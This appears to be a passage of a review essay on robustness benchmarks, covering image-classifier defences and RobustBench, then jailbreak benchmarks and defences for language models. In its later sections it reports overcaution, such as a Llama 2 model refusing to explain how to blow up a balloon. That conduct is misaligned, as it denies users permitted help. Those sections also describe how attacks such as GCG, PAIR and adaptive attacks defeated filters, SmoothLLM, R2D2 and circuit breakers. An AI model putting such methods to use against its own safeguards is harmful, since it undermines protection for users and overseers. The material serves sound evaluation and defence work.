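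Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that adversarial training also revived an idea that earlier researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed. The method had needed training examples from a better attack.

I would call this filtering on evidence, and the evidence is stronger than what Safety Gym produced against CPO. A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check, and in most cases the attackers used the inventors' own models or code. But the evidence applies to particular models, not to every use of an idea. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques may still have merit. They found that the network inside ME-Net had some robustness of its own, even though its inventors had not trained it on attacked images. Croce and Hein could not test some defences because their inventors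 didn't reply or couldn't supply a model or code. Adversarial training was also not the only survivor. On handwritten digits, the most robust model under AutoAttack, at 93.96%, came from a method that proves a minimum robustness, which was 93.32% for this model.

### A defence that AutoAttack overrated

An attack can prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. Tramèr and colleagues observed that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack had only partly broken two of the four defences that both studies tested, and Tramèr and colleagues broke those two completely with their own attacks. AutoAttack also can't run directly on many methods that detect and reject adversarial images. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences.

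"Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, shows how large the error can be. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and takes predictions from several layers of the network. It combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the predictions and then uses a middling score for each class, such as the third-highest, so that one fooled layer can't determine the answer. The defence did well against AutoAttack. Changes to an image that push the prediction toward "cat" also look a little like a cat, a property that researchers associate with robust networks.

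Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its inventors' code and built up an attack in stages. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, aimed at a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
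| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The change that most strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10 was to replace CrossMax with a simple average, make adversarial images for that easier network, and then use them on the real defence. CrossMax had masked the gradient. An existing diagnostic test would have revealed the problem earlier. It retrains the last layer of a network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The original attack code passed only 60% of the time.

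The attackers also made a mistake. In the first version of their report, the attack ran in several stages and measured the permitted change from the end of the previous stage, not from the original image, so the total change could be ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. To avoid such errors, Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program. Attack results can be wrong, but they are easier to check than a claim that no attack exists.

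### Similar cases since then

Researchers have continued to find defences that look stronger under standard attacks than they are. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) deals with defences that add "dummy" classes to a network. Most standard attacks only search for an image that makes some other class score higher than the correct one. The dummy class is an easy way to meet that goal, but the defence can translate the dummy answer back into the correct label, so the attack stops at a harmless image. Better settings wouldn't fix this, because the attack's objective is wrong.

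Defences that clean up an image before classifying it have had similar trouble. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with an image generator, from a claimed 46% to 9%. Newer versions use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, Kassis and colleagues found that faulty gradients and testing each image only once had inflated the results for these defences too. The review also reports that TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain settings. Each adversarially trained model therefore needs its own test, even though this family of methods survived.

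AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard. It takes little effort to run, and a defence that fails it needs no further study. If a defence passes, someone still has to work out what in its design might conceal weaknesses and build an attack to match. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls for the same testing of language model defences, and judges such testing to be in a worse state than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

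## What did the RobustBench leaderboard reward, and what did it leave out?

AutoAttack gave researchers a common attack, but its results were still scattered across papers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with a library of downloadable models. The field had already produced more than 3,000 papers, and it was often unclear which defences worked. The leaderboard made this much clearer, and variants of adversarial training ranked highest. Since then, the largest gains have come from more training images and computing power, with smaller gains from new training algorithms. The entry rules exclude several kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't test reliably.

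### Entry rules and corrections

RobustBench ranks image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet under white-box attacks. In the main tables, an attacker can change each colour value by up to the usual limit of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. Another CIFAR-10 table instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 0.5, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Separate tables use average accuracy to score classifiers on common corruptions such as fog, with no attacker.

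To enter, a team must publish a paper and share its trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. The organisers may temporarily list a model they don't have, but they mark it as unverified. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the model's lowest accuracy under any attack so far.

AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-winners-take-all, the defence that had 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell to 7.4% when Square Attack was run from 30 random starting points instead of one.

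Corrections have also changed the top of the tables. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an already trained network. Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse models lead all four tables that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Stronger attacks reduced these figures to 73.10% and 58.92%. The tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software use the lowest known accuracy, and in them each of the six MeanSparse models scores below an unmodified model of the same architecture. None of the claimed improvement remains in these tables, although attackers may have worked harder on MeanSparse than on the models it modifies, which would make the comparison somewhat uneven.

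### The current leaders

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, from a model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). On ImageNet it is 59.68%, from MIMIR, a method first published in December 2023. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the same two teams first. A month later, Bunzel found no model from after 2024 on the leaderboard. It is hard to tell whether progress has slowed or researchers have just stopped submitting models.

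### Early stopping

Before the leaderboard existed, many papers claimed to improve on basic adversarial training with a new algorithm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that stopping basic adversarial training earlier could match almost all of these gains.

Adversarially trained image classifiers get worse on new images when they train for longer, which usually doesn't happen with ordinary classifiers. Their robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Further training makes the network better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting them on new ones. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

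TRADES, then one of the strongest alternatives, had a reported accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. With the same architecture and attack, the basic method reached 57.7% when Rice and colleagues stopped training at the best point. TRADES also depended on early stopping. In their own run of TRADES, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when they let training finish.

Rice and colleagues had used the test images to choose when to stop training, which gives a method an unfair advantage. They therefore repeated the experiment on a smaller network, using 1,000 images held back from the training set to choose when to stop. This gave 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% from using the test images.

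They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalising large weights, hiding part of each image and blending pairs of images. None was clearly better than early stopping. Only more data helped much when combined with early stopping. With 500,000 extra photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, the smaller network reached 59.8%.

The early-stopped model later scored 53.4% under AutoAttack and TRADES scored 53.1%, though the early-stopped model used a network twice as wide. Early stopping thus revived basic adversarial training as a strong baseline, and researchers had reason to doubt small gains from new algorithms unless the new algorithm and the baseline had each been stopped at their best point.

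### More images and larger networks

The published tables allow a rough comparison of the sources of later gains on CIFAR-10. The networks are WideResNets, a common design for image classification, and the two numbers give depth and width.

| Change | Network | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the network's weights as well as the images during training | 34-10 | 53.1% | 56.2% |
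| Larger network, no extra images | 34-20 to 70-16 | 56.8% | 57.1% |
| Extra photographs | 70-16 | 57.1% | 65.9% |
| Larger network, with 100 million generated images | 28-10 to 70-16 | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| Images from a better generator | 70-16 | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| New loss function, with generated images | 28-10 | 67.3% | 67.7% |

The gains are only approximate because some of these pairs come from different teams and differ in other ways. Still, extra photographs helped far more than anything else, and a larger network hardly helped until it had more training images. With 100 million generated images, the much smaller ResNet-18 network reached 58.5%, higher than the large 70-16 network's score without extra data.

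Training on generated images was a new idea, not just a way to use more computation, but it takes a lot of computation to do well. The leaderboard has no column for the computation used in training. It has one for extra data, but the early standings marked a model trained on additional synthetic images as using none, and mentioned the images only in a note. A 2020 method designed to make adversarial training need less computation ranks 74th of the 75 defended models in the main CIFAR-10 table, with 43.2% robust accuracy. Within adversarial training, the leaderboard did reward good ideas, but mostly those that could make use of a lot of computation.

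### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much further larger budgets could take robustness. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, their terms shrink toward zero, leaving E, the error that no amount of scaling removes. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images.

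According to the formula, the previous record holder's network was too large for the amount of computation it used. With the same amount, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier one of 267 million, so better allocation added about one point. Bartoldson and colleagues then gained about two more points by using more computation, reaching 73.71% with a model that used 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

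Robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. This estimate extrapolates to around a billion times the computation used for the record model, so it could be far off. But even if it is a thousand times too high, scaling alone is not a practical solution.

Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record model had misclassified. From their answers, the team judged 727 invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network, since the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else.

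If people correctly classified every image that the model got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. This doesn't measure how well people resist attacks, since the attacks targeted the network, and the sample was only three colleagues. But the invalid images are a problem by the benchmark's own standard, because Croce and colleagues took its perturbation limits from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the correct label would stay the same. These images make up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and without them the record model scores 79.5%.

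### The cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench sorts models by robust accuracy, so they get no credit for classifying unmodified images well. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. Where an ordinary classifier with exactly the same architecture was available, the defended models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images, depending on the table. The gap was smallest under the limit on the overall size of the change to an image and largest on CIFAR-100.

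Some defences lose less accuracy on unmodified images. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, is fourth on ImageNet with a robust accuracy of 58.5%, about 1.2 points behind the leader. But it correctly classifies 81.5% of unmodified images, compared with the leader's 78.6%. Anyone who expects attacks to be rare would probably prefer MixedNUTS.

### Defences that the rules exclude

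RobustBench doesn't accept classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round the input. To test them, researchers would have to use attacks that don't need gradients, which tend to be weaker, or choose a smooth substitute for each defence, which is hard to standardise. The rule probably excludes few competitive defences, since Croce and colleagues knew of none that relied on zero gradients alone.

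RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers for a different reason. They can give different answers to the same image, which makes robust accuracy ambiguous. If a classifier is right about an attacked image in 90% of runs, it will probably pass a single test, but an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Randomness also makes gradients noisy, and averaging them over many runs doesn't always produce a reliable attack. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, in which Zhang and colleagues found severe gradient masking, would have broken the rule against randomness.

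The last restriction applies to defences that solve an optimisation problem every time they classify an image. An attacker needs to know how changing the image affects the result of that calculation, and working this out can be very difficult or require a lot of computation. Testing these defences usually requires a specially designed attack.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these restrictions could bias the leaderboard, but they considered reliable results more important than accepting every defence. They promised to relax the rules once standard tests existed for the excluded kinds of defence. Restricting entries is sensible for a leaderboard, but it means that a defence's absence isn't evidence against it.

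### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove that a classifier is robust. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the answer can't change as long as the overall size of the attacker's change is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In practice, sampling gives a cautious lower estimate of p_A and a cautious upper estimate of p_B. With σ = 0.25 and only two possible answers, the radius is 0.32 when p_A is 90% and 0.58 when p_A is 99%.

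Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. It is a lower bound on the model's robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If one model has a certified accuracy of 50% and another has a robust accuracy of 60% under AutoAttack, either could be more robust, so ranking them by these figures would be misleading.

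Smoothing is also poorly suited to the most popular RobustBench table. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an overall change of about 1.74. To guarantee robustness to a change that large with a noise level of σ = 0.25, the classifier would have to give the same answer on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies, which nobody can check by sampling. More noise lowers this requirement but makes the image harder to recognise.

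Croce and colleagues recognise that a defence with a proof needs less suspicion than other randomised defences. They accept some provably robust models but focus on attacks, and they refer readers elsewhere for methods built around proofs. One recommended work, a survey by Li and colleagues, has its own leaderboard for certified accuracy. Readers could therefore still find smoothing, but anyone who read only the RobustBench tables could miss it.

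### Purification

A diffusion model can purify an image before classification by adding enough random noise to drown out the attacker's changes and then removing the noise step by step. The randomness breaks RobustBench's rules, and calculating a gradient through so many steps takes a lot of compute. Both problems make testing mistakes likely, such as the faulty gradients that inflated some earlier results.

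But such mistakes don't explain every purifier's score. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and then rebuild it. One, Hyperprior, masked the gradient, and its robust accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. Models that rebuild more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. Against one of these, the attack that used the true gradient was the strongest or a close second, as expected when nothing masks the gradient. At twice the usual limit, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better, so some masking may remain.

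Other defences that act while the model is in use have similar problems. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that, against two earlier defences, CAAA and SODEF, attacks using only a model's outputs were stronger than AutoAttack's white-box attacks. This is the same sign of masking that triggers RobustBench's warning.

The leaderboard still influences how researchers test purification. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses RobustBench's settings and reports beating the second-best method by 1.67 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.84 on ImageNet. Such small gains under AutoAttack are weak evidence for a purifier, because the purifier could easily produce them by hiding gradients from the attack, so adaptive attacks are the more important test.

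### Are small pixel changes a realistic threat?

In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers rarely have a reason to limit themselves to small pixel changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it or add a border, as long as people can still see what it shows. Limits on pixel changes make the problem easy to state mathematically, but they don't describe what these attackers want or can do.

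*Ares* (2022) blames this threat model for some of the lack of interest among people who use machine learning at work. It cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but described the subject as futuristic and lacked tools to study or prevent such attacks.

Robustness to small changes doesn't reliably carry over to other kinds of change. In one example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 74.4% of images with heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained models labelled only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all types of corruption on CIFAR-10. But on corrupted ImageNet images, one adversarially trained model scored 36.1%, lower than a smaller, ordinary network, which scored 39.5%.

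These results don't directly measure security, because no attacker chooses the fog. Still, a model that fails in ordinary fog is unlikely to withstand an attacker who can choose the worst possible fog. Croce and colleagues mentioned in their paper possible leaderboards for visible patches, several limits at once, and changes not used in a model's training. None of these appears in the tables they publish with their software.

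"RobustBench: a standardized adversarial robustness benchmark" describes resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warns that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. The best defence of the benchmark is that it poses a simple problem with a clear measure of success. If researchers can't protect a classifier of tiny photographs against changes that people barely notice, they will probably struggle with less restricted attackers too. This makes the problem worth studying, but it does little to justify using the top-ranked model, especially if that model makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

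Small changes are also worth studying for reasons unrelated to security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as a measure of progress in machine learning separate from ordinary performance. A network can classify normal images better than people do and still do no better than chance under attack, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently from people. Researchers have also studied robust models to learn how networks work and used them as starting points for training on new tasks.

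Even the simpler problem of defending image classifiers against small changes to an image remains unsolved after more than a decade. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues (2025) write that progress on it has been slow, often because of poor testing. They think the situation is worse for language models, where problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Unlike an image classifier, a chatbot has no single task to protect, and there is no obvious way to set a numerical limit on changes in wording like the benchmark's limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel.

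## How did jailbreak benchmarks sort the defences of language models?

In formal terms, a jailbreak is a prompt P for which

judge(model(P), G) = true

where G is the forbidden request. Any success rate therefore depends on the list of requests, the model under attack and the judge. In 2023, most research groups made all three choices themselves. Benchmarks released in early 2024 fixed many of these choices, and retests showed that early defences often worked only against the type of attack their inventors had in mind. A good score was still weak evidence of safety against attackers who adapt to a defence.

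### Why the results of 2023 were hard to compare

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, reviewed ten earlier papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different test set-ups. Few of the papers compared the same attacks. The maximum length of the model's answer, which no one had standardised, changed the measured success rate by up to 30% with the judges then in use.

AdvBench was the closest thing to a common test. It is a list of 520 harmful requests, released in 2023 together with GCG, an automated attack whose prompts contain a string of gibberish. A language model wrote the requests, and 24 of them are for bomb-making instructions. Researchers usually scored an attack by searching the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counting any answer without one as a success.

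That rule gives credit for useless answers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent. The original paper had printed the beginning of what looked like bomb-making instructions, but the full answers contained nothing anyone could act on.

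### What the benchmarks fixed

HarmBench and StrongREJECT appeared in February 2024. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, followed two months later.

| Benchmark | Requests | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | A search for refusal phrases |
| HarmBench | 510, of which 110 include an image | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned for the purpose, with a separate text-matching test for copyright |
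| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless | Llama 3 70B with written instructions |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | GPT-4o mini with a scoring rubric, or a small fine-tuned model |

HarmBench fixes the length of answers at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reserves 410 of its requests for final tests, so that nobody tunes a method on them. Its first evaluation ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Mazeika and colleagues also wanted requests whose answers would help a criminal more than a search engine does. One of the researchers searched Google for ten minutes on each of 20 requests from AdvBench and found answers to half. The same search found no answers to HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with specific background information.

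Five of the people behind RobustBench worked on JailbreakBench, and JailbreakBench's leaderboard reuses RobustBench's code. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which makes it easy to spot a defence that refuses everything. The benchmark includes a public archive of attack prompts but does not prescribe which attacks to use, because its designers expected good attacks to differ from one defence to the next. By default, it limits answers to 150 tokens, a different limit from HarmBench's, even though differences in this setting had made earlier results hard to compare.

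StrongREJECT mainly standardised the scoring. Its judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales them to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for persuasiveness gets (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5, while a refusal gets 0. HarmBench instead counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it writes doesn't work, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill.

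### Lenient judges had overstated many attacks

To compare judges, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers that four models had given under 17 attacks. The table shows how far each judge's average score exceeded the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows how closely each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

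| Judge | Average excess | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the answer is | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Judge from the PAIR attack paper | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.01 | 0.85 |

These errors inflated some attacks' scores more than others, which changed their ranking, and the phrase search tended to put the less useful attacks first. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that the attacks best at getting a model to comply also tend to make its answers worse. They tested this by running 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The attacks that had most often got other models to comply lowered the quality of Dolphin's answers, and they also lowered GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions.

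On the full set of 313 requests, only two of the 37 attacks averaged more than 0.5 against GPT-4o. PAIR and PAP, which use readable prompts written by another language model, scored highest. The models were still unsafe, since an attacker who picked the best of the 37 attacks for each request would have averaged 0.95. But defenders could see from the results which attacks deserved their attention.

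The new judges also disagree with each other, and each team found that its own did best. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. Their Llama 3 judge agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, HarmBench's 78.3% and the phrase search 56%. HarmBench's judge scored low mainly because it wrongly flagged many of 100 harmless examples, which the other two teams' comparisons did not include in the same form. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a later comparison of six judges, favours StrongREJECT and HarmBench over JailbreakBench, whose judge makes one overall decision instead of scoring separate criteria. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that changing the judge tends to change a model's score more than changing the requests does.

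### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, adapted several ideas from image defences. Their simplest was a filter that rejects text a language model finds improbable. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

If a model gives each token of an ordinary sentence a probability of 0.1, the sentence's log perplexity is 2.3, while gibberish with a probability of 0.0001 per token scores 9.2. The filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold, which Jain and colleagues set at the highest score for any plain AdvBench request. It caught almost every GCG prompt. A stricter version, which checks the text in short stretches, caught them all but also blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions. Attacks adapted to the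 filter got past the stricter version at most 32% of the time.

JailbreakBench showed that this success was narrow. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, an open chatbot. The attackers reused prompts that had worked on the undefended model and did not try to get around the defences.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 4% | 17% |
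| PAIR | 69% | 69% | 55% | 0% |
| Popular template from the web | 90% | 90% | 73% | 1% |
| Prompt with random search | 89% | 88% | 68% | 24% |

The filter did nothing against readable prompts, so it counts as eliminated as a stand-alone defence. It is still used as a baseline, for example in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), which also runs SmoothLLM. Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of a prompt and has a safety classifier examine the rest, did best overall, but it needs many more checks for a long prompt than for a short one.

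In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the prompt before the chatbot sees it, with the aim of removing the attack but keeping the request. Against GCG, this lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for plain requests with no attack. On Alpaca, which complied with 95% of plain harmful requests, the rate was still 88%. Paraphrasing can therefore only restore safeguards the model already has. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 15%, and Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the rewriting model's weights can craft an attack that remains intact after paraphrasing.

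Of these defences, paraphrasing came closest to disappearing. Neither benchmark included a score for it. HarmBench's first evaluation concentrated on defences built into the model, and JailbreakBench's five baselines included replacing words with synonyms but not full paraphrasing. The idea survived in other methods, such as the one in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which makes several rewritten copies of a prompt and combines the results.

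### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied randomised smoothing, the noise-based image defence that RobustBench's rules exclude, to text. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and gets an answer to every copy. A judge labels each answer, and the defence returns one whose label matches the majority.

This works against GCG because its gibberish is fragile. Changing 10% of the characters was usually enough to disable it. If a changed copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the chance that the defence holds is

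Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

With ten copies and α = 0.8, that is 99.4%. The calculation of α assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. That is roughly true of gibberish, but a person or a model can still read a normal sentence with a few typos.

Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%, roughly halved PAIR's, and kept that of an attack based on random search near zero. JailbreakBench, which Robey co-wrote, used different requests and a different judge, and reported that a version of the random-search attack succeeded against SmoothLLM 68% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on GPT-4. Robey thus helped publish a result that limited the claims made for his own method, as an inventor of CPO also did.

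SmoothLLM needs N times as many model runs, one for each altered copy of the prompt, and its random changes also worsen answers to ordinary prompts. With 20 copies and only 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no attack avoided a loss of accuracy on another test. When the changes made a prompt unreadable, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the older judges, which searched for set phrases, could count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

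Like the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM is still used mainly as a baseline. The benchmark evidence against it comes from readable attacks, but it did work against the kind of attack Robey and colleagues designed it to stop.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training held up best among image defences, but it was slow to reach chatbots because attacks on text take much more computation. Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG, a text attack, takes 100,000 to a million times as much as an image attack. They therefore trained a model on harmful prompts written by people instead, and GCG's success rate fell only from 96% to 95%.

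Mazeika and colleagues made the method affordable. Creating one GCG prompt from scratch took 20 minutes, so their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and updates eight of them at each training step. It then adjusts the model to lower the sum of

−log(1 − p(harmful opening)) and −log p(refusal)

plus an ordinary training loss that preserves its general abilities. If the model would begin the harmful answer with a probability of 0.9, the first term is 2.3. At 0.1, it is only about 0.1. The whole training run took 16 hours on eight graphics processors.

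In HarmBench's first evaluation, GCG attacks succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, and R2D2 had the third-lowest average success rate over all attacks of any model tested. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged that it improved less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), three of whom had also worked on HarmBench, measured how much less in a retest reported in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The retest figures are attack success rates on models from the Mistral family.

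| Attack | Ordinary safety training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP, similar to PAIR | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 was best against GCG, the attack used in its training, but helped little against PAIR and TAP. The retest suggested that training against GCG alone would not protect a model generally. How much R2D2 lost in general ability is uncertain. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but HarmBench reports 6.5 for the comparison model, while Zou and colleagues report 7.6. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents R2D2 as an example of the adversarial training that HarmBench supports.

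### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tried to make their defence independent of the attack. Whatever prompt an attacker uses, the model has to represent harmful content internally before it can write it. Their training changes that representation. For harmful text, it minimises

max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))

where r_old and r_new are the internal signals of the original and the retrained model. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For harmless text, the training instead minimises the distance between r_old and r_new, so that normal behaviour stays the same. When the retrained model starts on a harmful answer, its internal state no longer supports a coherent continuation.

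This method gave the best scores so far on HarmBench's requests. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. The protection was strongest for types of harm that resembled the training examples, so it depended more on the training data than on the attack used.

In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, defeated most of twelve published defences, usually with success rates above 90%. Circuit breakers were among those defeated, although they had done well against the benchmark's existing attacks. It is unclear how widely they are used in 2026.

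A simpler defence from the same paper has done better since. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the model's internal signals and stop the answer if they looked harmful. The simplest version, a linear probe, let through an average of 19.0% of attacks on Mistral, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. They noted that nobody had attacked the probes directly and left that for future work. By 2026, linear probes were part of a commercial defence.

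### Separate input and output classifiers

That defence is a form of filtering, which the benchmarks did little to promote. According to Mazeika and colleagues, filtering was already the most common defence in deployed systems in early 2024, but they left it out of their ranking to concentrate on the models themselves.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence from Anthropic that uses two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so it can update the rules by generating new examples. The output classifier stops many common jailbreaks regardless of the prompt used. The input classifier catches prompts designed to disguise the answer from the output classifier.

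Judging answers without their context turned out to be a weakness, so Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the output classifier with one that reads the whole exchange. Classifiers that need little compute now screen all traffic and pass suspicious conversations to classifiers that need more, and linear probes add a further check. The system uses a fortieth as much compute as their basic exchange classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

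In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the classifier defence, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. Attackers had a lot of time, but the standard for success was also high, since an attack that got seven full answers would not count. The result can't be compared directly with a HarmBench success rate. Still, it makes classifiers the defence with the best evidence of practical use in 2026, a position they reached largely without a leaderboard.

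### Needless refusals

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. *XSTest* (2023) measures excessive refusal with safe prompts that look dangerous. It has 250 of these in ten categories, according to *AdaSteer* (2025). One version of Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon. *XSTest* concluded that such models had become too sensitive to particular words.

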